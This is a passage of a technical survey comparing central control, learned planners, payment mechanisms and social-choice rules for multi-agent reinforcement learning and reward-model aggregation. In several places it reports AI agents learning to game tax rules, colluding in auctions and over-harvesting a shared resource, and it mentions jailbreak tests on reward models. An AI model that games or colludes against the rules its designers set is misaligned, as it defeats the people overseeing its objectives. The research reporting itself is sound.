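MARP could use a central critic while each agent still chooses its actions locally. During training, the network that estimates each PPO agent's future reward could receive all five agents' observations. This should make the estimates less noisy, but the agents would still pursue their own shares unless the designer also gave them a common payoff.

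### Teams of language models

The most systematic recent comparison of central and decentralised teams used language models. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They kept the prompts and tools the same and gave single agents and teams the same total budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes).

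In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task, hands out the parts and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all agents exchange messages in rounds of debate until they agree. Independent agents work in parallel, and the system simply joins their answers. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents also message each other directly.

Average success rates for five of the tasks were:

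| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

The two kinds of team are within five percentage points of each other in every row, and neither is consistently ahead. The choice between a team and a single agent matters far more, since teams gained more than 25 points in finance and lost more than 23 in Minecraft. In the sixth task, working at a computer's command line, the centralised team also did worse than one agent (27.8% against 34.4%). Results for that task and for fixing software are rough, because each model attempted only 20 problems with each structure.

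The single agent is the closest of these systems to a central controller, because one model has all the information and chooses every action. An orchestrator only delegates, and its workers decide how to use their tools, which helps to explain the results. To make an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Financial research is easier to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news.

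Coordination also uses up the token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a decentralised team 26.1 and a centralised team 27.7. At about 4,800 tokens per attempt, the single agent had around 670 tokens per turn and the teams had 170 to 180. In centralised teams, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator.

Kim and colleagues find that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is their most robust result, though the decentralised team's gain in office work is an exception. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an elaborate team structure doesn't help if the underlying model is too weak. It also finds that larger teams were no more consistent from one run to the next, so a system can have a higher average score without reliably solving any particular task.

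### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents, 7.8 in decentralised teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from many documents, cites the highest and lowest of them as a reason for using a coordinator. But the factors don't measure how often agents failed. On average, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the error factor had no significant effect on success by itself.

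Checking seems to help, with or without a central coordinator. Answers contradicted themselves 16.8% of the time with independent agents, 11.5% with debate and 9.1% with an orchestrator. For missing context, the rates were 24.1%, 11.2% and 8.3%. The orchestrator did modestly better than debate, but most of the improvement came from having any check at all.

Most of this evidence is about how agents coordinate during a task. Kim and colleagues didn't train the models on a learned reward, and the agents in a team had no competing interests. The language models that destroyed their orchards in Harvest each had their own score, and an orchestrator that only hands out work would not change what each gained by eating the last apple. The comparison therefore can't show whether a system like MARP would do better or worse than a central controller.

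### Delay, privacy and the failure of the centre

A central controller's performance is limited by its connection to the agents. In Harvest, each agent sees about 420 squares, so five agents would have to send roughly 2,100 squares of information at every step and wait for an answer. This takes almost no time in a simulation, but Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box, which lose pushing time when they communicate.

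Delay can make a central controller do worse than agents acting on their own. Suppose that the patches in the two-patch example change at random at every step and the controller's information is one step old. The controller then has no information about the current patches and can do no better than always sending the same agent to harvest. This is right half of the time, while agents acting on their own current observations are right 75% of the time. If patches changed only once in 100 steps, the delay would hardly matter and the controller would do better. Central control is therefore better suited to slow decisions, such as how much of the orchard to leave untouched this season, than to quick ones.

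Local action protects privacy better than central control, but only if training is local too. A central controller must receive everything the agents see for as long as they act. Once trained, MARP's agents don't have to send anything, but during training its buffer records everything that every agent sees and does. This is harmless for robots in an orchard. If the agents worked in people's homes, the training data could reveal as much as the data sent to a controller.

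If a central controller breaks down, every agent loses its instructions at once. Li and colleagues list resilience to partial failures among the advantages of spreading control across agents. Trained MARP agents would keep working if the reward model went offline. During training, though, a faulty or tampered reward model can mislead all five agents within a few updates. This may be harder to notice than a breakdown because the agents keep acting.

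Power is concentrated in both systems. Whoever runs a controller can order any agent to do anything at any moment. In MARP, whoever chooses the collective measure influences the agents more slowly and less precisely, but still influences all of them, and the agents have no other reward to weigh against it. Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could be misused to manipulate populations, and call for transparency and oversight. They also point out that social media platforms already steer collective behaviour by maximising engagement, and argue that an explicit objective such as fairness would at least be open to inspection. The people affected can inspect the objective only if they can find out what it is, and the network trained on it is much harder to inspect than a published formula.

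MARP's single judge and shared reward model are central points in an otherwise decentralised system. Caftory and colleagues suggest giving agents their own reward models, suited to their roles or what they can observe. This would remove one shared point of failure, but if all the models learned from the same judge's rankings, the choice of what counts as a good outcome would be as centralised as before.

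## A planner that sets rules and payments

Both MARP and central control assume that the designer owns the agents and can decide what they pursue. Wolpert and colleagues contrasted this designer with an antitrust regulator, who has to use laws to influence companies that already have their own motives. A designer who writes the rewards doesn't need the agents to report honestly. But if five companies each sent a robot into the orchard, nobody could rewrite all five rewards. A central planner could only change what the companies gain or lose from their robots' actions, and might have to ask them how much they value the apples.

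The planner can tax the harm an agent does to others. In the earlier example, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 now and loses 0.8 later, while the other four agents lose 3.2 in total. If the planner charges 3.2 for eating that apple, the eater ends up with $1 - 0.8 - 3.2 = -3$, the same as the group's net loss, so the tax turns an own-share reward into an aligned one.

In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024) point out that such a tax requires an authority that knows the size of the harm quite accurately and can enforce payment. The alternative is cap-and-trade, in which the planner issues a fixed number of permits and lets the owners trade them. The planner has to know how many apples a patch can spare, but not what an apple is worth to each company, because trading sets the price.

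### Groves payments and the Clarke term

Sometimes the planner has to choose an outcome itself, such as which company may harvest a patch this season. The best choice depends on values that only the companies know, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Groves payments remove this reason. Let $v_i(x)$ be the value of outcome $x$ to participant $i$. Everyone reports their values, the planner picks the outcome with the highest reported total, and participant $i$ pays

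$$p_i = h_i(v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x)$$

The term $h_i$ may depend on the other participants' reports but not on $i$'s own. Subtracting the payment from what the outcome is worth to $i$ gives its payoff:

$$v_i(x) - p_i = \sum_j v_j(x) - h_i(v_{-i})$$

This has the same form as the aligned rewards from the bar experiment, a group score minus a term the agent can't affect. If participant $i$ reports honestly, the planner picks the outcome that maximises $i$'s payoff, so lying can't increase it. This holds whatever the others report, so participants don't have to guess each other's strategies.

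The usual choice for $h_i$ is the Clarke term, the highest total value the others could have had without participant $i$. Participant $i$'s payoff is then the group's total with $i$ minus the best total without $i$. This is a difference reward whose default is that the participant is absent. Wolpert and colleagues' version keeps the other agents' actions fixed, whereas here the planner chooses the best outcome again for those who remain.

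Suppose that companies A, B and C bid for the sole right to harvest a patch, which is worth 10, 7 and 4 to them:

| Company | Value | Others' best total without it | Others' total in the chosen outcome | Payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wins) | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A pays the second-highest bid, so this is a second-price auction. If A bid 8 instead of 10, it would still pay 7, and if it bid 6, it would lose the patch. If B bid 12, it would win but pay 10 for a patch it values at 7. If the winner paid its own bid instead, A would try to bid just over 7, but it would have to guess B's bid.

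### What honest reports cost

In this example, the companies pay 7 in total and get none of it back. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) counts such payments as a loss to the group and studies ways to return part of them. In the Bailey–Cavallo mechanism, each of $n$ bidders receives $1/n$ of the second-highest bid among the others. A and B would each get back 4/3 and C would get 7/3, so 5 of the 7 would return to the companies. No company's refund depends on its own bid, so each still does best by bidding honestly.

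The planner can also run a deficit. Ng and colleagues consider one buyer and one seller. Suppose the buyer values a good at 10 and the seller values it at 6. With the Clarke term, the buyer pays 6, but the seller receives nothing for giving up the good and so would refuse to take part. If the planner sets $h_i$ to zero for both, the buyer still pays 6 but the seller receives 10, so the planner has to pay the remaining 4.

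Collusion is a more serious problem, because honesty is guaranteed to be best only for a participant acting alone. Suppose that resting a patch is worth 10 to A, while harvesting it now is worth 3 each to B and C. With honest reports, the planner rests the patch. If B and C each claim that harvesting is worth 20, the planner harvests, and neither pays anything, because the other's report alone would have outweighed A's. The total value falls from 10 to 6. Agents may learn to collude without anyone intending it. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which deep Q-learning agents in repeated auctions colluded more often when winners paid their own bids than in second-price auctions.

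Calculating the payments takes one optimisation with all $N$ participants and another with each participant left out in turn. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), on trading cuts in electricity supply, therefore uses Clarke payments only as a benchmark, and also mentions possible deficits. In *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025), the planner chooses a whole policy for a sequence of decisions. With five companies in Harvest, this would mean solving six central-control problems. The same argument for honesty applies, provided that the planner finds the best policy. If it found only a fairly good one, a company might gain by lying to steer the planner towards a better one.

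Groves payments also serve only one kind of collective objective. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that Roberts proved in 1979. It shows that, in general, if participants must have a reason to be honest, a planner can be sure of optimising only weighted sums of their own objectives. Equality is not such a sum, but MARP could train agents towards it because no one had to report anything truthfully.

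### The AI Economist

A planner can act on what it observes instead of asking agents for reports. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to set income taxes in a simulated economy, where agents collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses to earn coins. More skilled agents earn more coins per house. An agent's reward rises with its coins after tax, though less with each additional coin, and falls with its labour. The planner observes trades but not skill. It sets a rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

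Higher taxes raised equality but gave agents less reason to work. The economy without taxes always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. In one version, the planner's objective was equality times productivity, so a tax that raised equality from 0.5 to 0.6 was worthwhile if it reduced productivity by less than a sixth. In another, the objective was an average of the agents' utilities that gave more weight to those with low incomes.

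The agents learn to do well under the current taxes while the planner learns which taxes lead to good outcomes. Learning both at once is unstable, because each change in the taxes changes what the agents should do, and the planner can't judge a tax properly until the agents have adapted. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the learning. They phased in the penalty for labour, then exposed the agents to highly random taxes before letting the planner optimise the taxes.

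They first checked the method in a one-step economy with 100 agents, for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived the optimal tax. The learned taxes closely matched his. In the full simulation, on an open map, they improved on Saez's formula by these amounts:

| Planner's objective | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Income-weighted utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

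Zheng and colleagues made the comparison fair to the formula by searching for the setting that made it perform best. The formula fell short because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy fewer materials, which reduced the incomes of gatherers in much lower tax brackets. But the planner's lead over the formula was smaller with ten agents than with four, so the results are weak evidence about a large economy.

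The agents also learned to game the taxes by moving income between years. Suppose, for simplicity, that the first 100 coins earned in a year are taxed at 40% and anything above that at 10%. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, but one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays only 50. Swapping the two rates would remove the advantage, and Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a progressive schedule modelled on US federal taxes. The learned planner achieved higher welfare despite the gaming.

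*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen objective and on which responses the simulation leaves out. Real taxpayers can emigrate or hide income, for example.

Caftory and colleagues name the AI Economist as the closest earlier work to MARP, but it used its objective without a reward model. At every step, the planner's reward was the change in the objective since the last step:

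$$r_{p,t} = \text{swf}_t - \text{swf}_{t-1}$$

Here $\text{swf}_t$ is social welfare at step $t$, calculated from what the agents have so far. Without discounting, the changes in social welfare add up to its final value minus its starting value. Harvest agents could likewise receive the change in the product of equality and efficiency, since a program can calculate both from the apples collected so far. This would be another useful baseline for MARP.

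### Learned rules with human players

People may not respond to rules as simulated agents do. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested a learned rule on people who played for money. In each of ten rounds, four players decided how many of their coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before the planner divided it. One player received 10 coins per round and the others between 2 and 10. Under equal division, each coin a player contributed returned only 0.4 coins to that player, so contributions declined over time.

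The researchers trained neural networks to imitate players from earlier games, and then trained a planner to win these simulated players' votes against a rival rule. The simulated votes followed the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. A player whose total payout, relative to its endowment, was higher by 1 under one rule had an 80% chance of voting for it. New groups of people then played under the learned rule and a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again:

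| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% | 776 |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their contribution | 60.8% | 740 |
| Payment by the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% | 1,744 |
| A rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% | 736 |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% | 244 |

The learned rule also paid people roughly by the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It beat the rule most like it by the smallest margin, and had no reliable lead over that rule when wealth was most unequal.

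The rule trained on rational players failed when players started with unequal wealth. It paid mainly the three poorer players, which should have won it a majority, but the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. A planner trained on the wrong model of its participants can therefore fail even when its objective is right.

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a game closer to Harvest. A common pool starts with 200 units, which is also its maximum. Each round, the planner hands out units to four players, who keep some and return the rest, and whatever they return grows by 40%. If the pool runs out, it can't recover. This planner's objective was the total that players kept over the whole game. In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of four rules for up to 40 rounds:

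| Rule | Games that ended with all four players still active |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% |
| Shares proportional to what each player last returned | 0% |
| Learned planner | 55% |

Equal shares encouraged free-riding. Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing from then on, and so could never return anything again. The learned planner also cut off players who kept too much, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Under the learned planner, players kept about 150% more in total than under proportional shares, the next best rule, and the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional shares.

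The researchers then wrote a simple formula that imitates this behaviour. With $R$ units in the pool and $c_i$ for the amount that player $i$ last returned, player $i$ receives

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

At 180 units, $w$ is about 0.10, so the shares are nearly proportional. At 195 units, it is about 0.57, so more than half of the pool is split equally. In a second experiment, this formula did not differ significantly from the learned planner in how much players kept, and it produced more equality. A retrained planner later achieved a higher total than the formula but still produced less equality. Players preferred the formula and rated it fairer and easier to understand. Part of that preference may be due to the instructions, which explained the formula clearly but described only the goal of the learned planner.

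Players in the game can't take more than they receive, so the planner can exclude a free-rider by offering nothing. The planner would lack this power in an open orchard.

### Agents that pay each other, share losses or sign contracts

Agents can also change each other's incentives without a planner. Suppose that the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. The payoffs become

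| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. But each player would do even better by collecting the payment without making its own. A binding contract solves this. If both sign an agreement that a lone defector owes the cooperator 1.5, the payoffs are the same as in the table, and neither can back out. Someone must still identify the defector and collect the money, so part of the planner's job remains. Koster and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which people cooperated more once they could sign contracts that enforced minimum contributions.

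Without contracts, an agent can learn when paying is worthwhile. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, reviews early methods of this kind. In one of them, agent $j$ receives its reward from the game plus whatever the other agents choose to give it:

$$r^j = r^{j,\text{game}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i, a^{-i})$$

Agent $i$ learns the parameters $\eta^i$ of its own incentive function, which sets the rewards it gives other agents based on what it observes and what they do. While learning, it accounts for how these rewards will change the recipients' behaviour. In another method, agents could give each other gifts, and cooperation was most successful when gifts were deducted from the giver's own reward. Chelărescu warns that most of this work assumes similar agents. A competitor with the same power to reward others could train them to act against their own interests.

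Loss-sharing ties the agents' payoffs together directly. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, if each player gives a share $s$ of its payoff to the other, defecting against a cooperator earns $3(1-s)$ instead of 3. Once $s$ is above one third, cooperating earns more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Willis and colleagues restored the orchard's yield by having selfish agents exchange rewards this way.

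Kwon and colleagues let agents learn how much of their losses to share, and asked which collective objectives this can achieve. In their version of the dilemma, each player chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and selfish players both choose 0. If the players only redistribute losses, sharing can lead them both to efforts below one half, or both to efforts above it, but not one to a high effort and the other to a low one. If they may also discard part of the losses, every combination of efforts is achievable. Sharing has no effect when all agents already have the same objective, because any mixture of identical losses is the same loss, so it could not steer those agents towards a new objective.

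More recently, *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to make cooperation voluntary by letting agents decide whether to join a federation. The federation averages its members' policies and pulls each member's policy towards the average, so members share what they have learned rather than money. Dong and colleagues report that agents who stay out earn less, so even a selfish agent has a reason to join. In three tasks with scarce resources, though, the federation and plain independent PPO had the highest collective returns of the methods compared. The federation's benefit in those tasks is therefore more likely to be a fairer distribution than a larger total.

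### Newcomers, departures and responsibility

These systems differ most from MARP when an outsider controls one of the agents. Suppose a company replaces one of MARP's five trained agents with its own robot, which earns a point per apple. The reward model has no influence on the robot, which can eat any lone apples the other four leave on the trees. Further training would only teach those four how to respond to the robot. Caftory and colleagues didn't test such a replacement.

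A tax applies to the newcomer as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a tax of more than 1 on defecting removes the temptation to defect for any player that cares about its score. Loss-sharing does not guarantee this. If one player gives away a third of its payoff and the second keeps all of its own, the second earns 3 by defecting against a cooperator and about 2.7 by cooperating. The second player therefore defects, and the first player's best response is to defect too.

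MARP can handle departures more easily. Its reward model scores one agent at a time, so it can keep running with four agents, although its predictions may be out of date because the trees now feed fewer agents. Clarke payments only need to be recalculated. A learned tax may need retraining, since the AI Economist's best tax schedules changed with the number of agents and with who had access to resources.

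Each kind of planner also needs different information. MARP's designer must see every agent's observations and actions during training and control the agents' rewards. Groves payments require honest reports about every possible outcome, but no access to the agents' code. A tax planner needs neither reports nor access to code, but has to observe the taxed behaviour and predict how the agents will respond. Zheng and colleagues trained on a billion simulated steps to find those responses, far more than anyone could try on a real economy.

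Responsibility depends on who owns the agents. If MARP's agents strip the orchard, the designer chose the objective and supplied every reward, so nobody else is obviously to blame. Under a tax, each company is responsible for what its robot does, and the planner is responsible for the rates. This division works better if people can understand the rule. Zheng and colleagues could not intuitively explain the shapes of their tax schedules, and they warn that someone could use a future version to increase inequality and hide this behind the system's output. The 2025 allocation formula fits on one line, so a player who received nothing could check why.

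Voting gives participants some control, but it doesn't protect everyone equally. Koster and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a planner trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggested adding protections to its objective. They also presented their method as a way to develop policies for people to consider, and rejected letting it govern.

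## Combining many people's objectives into one

Like a vote, any collective measure settles whose interests count and how much, even when it is a short formula. Take efficiency times equality, which MARP's agents learned to increase. Let $\mu$ be the mean number of apples per agent and $G$ the Gini coefficient. With $N$ agents and $T$ steps,

$$\text{efficiency} \times \text{equality} = \frac{N}{T}\,\mu\,(1-G)$$

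Because $N$ and $T$ are the same in every episode, this product ranks episodes exactly as $\mu(1-G)$ does. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that expression, with income in place of apples, in the 1970s as a measure of a society's welfare.

Sen's function also equals the smaller of two people's incomes, averaged over random draws in which the same person can be drawn twice. For five agents, ordered from poorest to richest, this gives their apples weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, divided by 25. An extra apple for the poorest agent raises the measure nine times as much as one for the richest, as long as the order stays the same. A designer who picks this measure accepts that ratio, perhaps without calculating it. The measure also leaves out anyone other than the five agents, such as the people who will eat the apples, and treats an apple as equally valuable to each agent.

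### Sum, product and minimum

Suppose that three people have to live with one of three harvest plans, and value them as follows:

| Plan | Values to the three people | Sum | Product | Minimum | Sen's function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 6, 1 | **19** | 72 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Y | 8, 5, 3 | 16 | **120** | 3 | **4.2** |
| Z | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** | 4.0 |

The sum favours X, the minimum favours Z, and the product, which economists call Nash welfare, favours Y. Under the product, doubling one person's value makes up for halving another's, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little.

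The choice also depends on the scale used for each person. If we multiply the third person's values by 10, the sum switches from X to Z, while the product still picks Y. If we instead add 10 to them, the sum still picks X, but the product switches from Y to X. The sum requires units that are comparable between people, the product requires a meaningful zero, and the minimum requires both. Rewards fitted to comparisons have neither, so MAGPIE couldn't solve its scale problem by multiplying the judges' rewards instead of adding them.

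### Arrow's theorem

If values can't be compared between people, a designer might use only their rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least two people and three options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
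- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences the group always follows.

A reward model gives every option a number, so it always produces a complete and consistent ranking. Any method that fits one to people's rankings must therefore break one of the other conditions for some populations, though not necessarily for the one it is used on. If an odd number of people disagree only about how much of the orchard to leave untouched, and each likes a plan less the further it is from their ideal share, majority voting between pairs of plans gives a consistent ranking, with the median person's ideal share at the top.

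Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply when a rule can use amounts that are comparable across agents. MARP's formulas do this by counting apples, which assumes that an apple is worth the same to every agent.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns choices under risk. Suppose that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, as does the group, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers any gamble that some people prefer and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

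Reinforcement learning maximises an expected total, so the condition on the group holds automatically. A designer who also accepts the condition about indifference must use a weighted sum. Other measures can lead to choices that everyone opposes. Suppose two people care only about their expected number of apples. Under one policy, a coin flip decides which of them gets 10 apples and which gets none. Under another, each gets 3. Both people prefer the coin flip, which gives each an average of 5. But Sen's function scores the coin flip at 2.5, because the apples are split unequally in every episode, and the other policy at 3. Agents trained on this measure would learn the second policy, even though both people prefer the first.

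A designer who wants every season to be fair can still reasonably reject Harsanyi's condition and use Sen's function. The theorem also doesn't specify which weights to use. Equal weights are meaningful only once someone has decided how to compare one person's utility scale with another's.

### Pooling comparisons from people who disagree

In practice, designers usually put everyone's comparisons into one dataset without choosing a rule for combining them. The reward model is given the options but not who judged them, so it has to fit one score per option to conflicting labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn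 uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score.

Suppose that 55% of people rank three plans A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Plan | Preferred to the others by | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% (over B), 55% (over C) | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% (over A), 100% (over C) | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% (over A), 0% (over B) | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to B, but the reward model ranks B first and predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. A single score per plan can't reproduce all three percentages, and B's score rises because everyone prefers B to C. Without C, A would win. This breaks Arrow's third condition, because C affects how the group ranks A and B.

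In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. B is broadly acceptable, since nobody ranks it last. They also point out that developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This changes the voting rule to one that counts how many pairwise contests each option wins, although it looks like a way to clean up noisy data. In the example, A comes first under this rule because it wins both of its contests.

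The winner also depends on how often each option appears. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which the two options in a pair come from any fixed distribution. In that version, B beats A only if C makes up more than 10% of the options drawn, so adding near-copies of C to the dataset could change the winner from A to B. One remedy they describe gives less weight to options that have many close neighbours, though someone has to define "close".

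This would matter for MARP if people who disagreed with each other replaced its formula. MARP's buffer holds the agents' recent behaviour, so a long run of stripped orchards could change which of two healthy orchards the reward model scores higher.

### How strongly people feel

Whether B or A is better on average depends on information that the rankings leave out. Here are two sets of values that both fit them:

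| | 55% of people: A, B, C | 45% of people: A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

If people always choose the plan they value more, the comparisons are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data. Borda count recovers it when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Requiring the same distribution means that no option can be more divisive than another.

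In one example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but greatly harms the students who need the money.

They also measured the effect in a real dataset where the hidden disagreement was between two criteria. Half of the labels recorded which chatbot response was more helpful, and half which was less harmful. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

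To address this, the researchers predicted a range of scores for each response, wide when judges disagree, and ranked responses by the low end of the range. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. In Harvest, ranking plans the same way would favour those that no group of judges strongly dislikes. That protects minorities, but it also lets a small group block a change that most people want.

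### When a unanimous preference loses

Borda count at least respects unanimity, but a real reward model may not, because it can't set each option's score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about models that score an option by a weighted sum of its features. For a wide class of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, there are populations in which everyone prefers one option but the fitted model scores the other higher.

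Suppose the features are yield and equality, on some scale, and people have seen four episodes:

| Episode | Yield | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 |

Sixty percent of people want high yield and 40% want low yield, to spare the trees. Everyone also likes equality, but cares less about it. So 60% choose the higher-yield episode whenever yields differ, and everyone prefers episode 2 to episode 1, which has the same yield but less equality. The model has to predict about 60% support for both episode 3 and episode 4 over episode 1, although episode 4's yield advantage is ten times as large. It can do this only by giving equality a negative weight. The fitted weights are about 0.3 for yield and −2.5 for equality, so the model ranks episode 1 above episode 2, contrary to everyone's preference. The unanimous comparison has little influence on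 the fit because the two episodes differ only slightly in equality.

Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in richer kinds of model. They don't expect unanimity to be common in practice, but they think a voting rule should at least respect it when it occurs.

### How much average welfare can be lost

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use the theory of voting to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang later compared methods by their distortion in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 may therefore give people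 only half the average utility they could have had.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means more reliable choices. If each person gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

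The bound is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 at $\beta = 5$, where a person picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 over 99% of the time. The worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices show how strongly they feel. Someone who barely prefers one option will often choose the other, while someone with a strong preference rarely will.

For large $\beta$, the worst case for Borda count is at least about twice this bound. Gölz and colleagues prove that another rule, maximal lotteries, matches the bound. It assigns each option a probability so that no other option, or mix of options, would win more than half of the comparisons against the resulting lottery. In the 55/45 example, it always chooses A. If three equally large groups rank the plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer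 C to A. The lottery gives each plan a probability of one third.

Halpern and colleagues also discuss objectives other than average utility. If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which everyone is indifferent between two options produces the same 50/50 vote as one split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents. Nash welfare can favour different options in the two cases. They cite two studies showing that two comparisons per person provide enough information, under fairly mild assumptions about the population. A designer who wants to protect minorities should therefore record which judge gave each label and ask every judge for more than one comparison.

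### Reasons to misreport

So far people have answered honestly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward dishonest answers. In the 55/45 example, the majority could rank B last, pretending to prefer C to B. If all of them do this, B's Borda count falls from 0.725 to 0.45 and A wins with 0.55. The minority can respond by ranking C first. Everyone then claims to prefer C to B, and C wins with 0.725, although everyone would rather have B.

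Changing the voting rule doesn't generally remove judges' incentive to misreport their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with at least three possible outcomes, every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship gives someone a reason to lie in some situation. Payment rules can be designed to remove this incentive, but judges would then have to pay for their influence. In a large dataset, each judge has little effect and may not know how others answer, so the problem is more serious when a few organised groups provide most of the labels.

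### Learning several objectives

A designer can learn more than one reward model instead of combining everyone's preferences into one. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PREC, which learns a few reward models for a larger number of users. Each user marks short clips of a robot's behaviour as good or bad. The program assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their labels, refits the models, and repeats. Each user also has a small influence on the other models, so that a model with few users doesn't become unstable.

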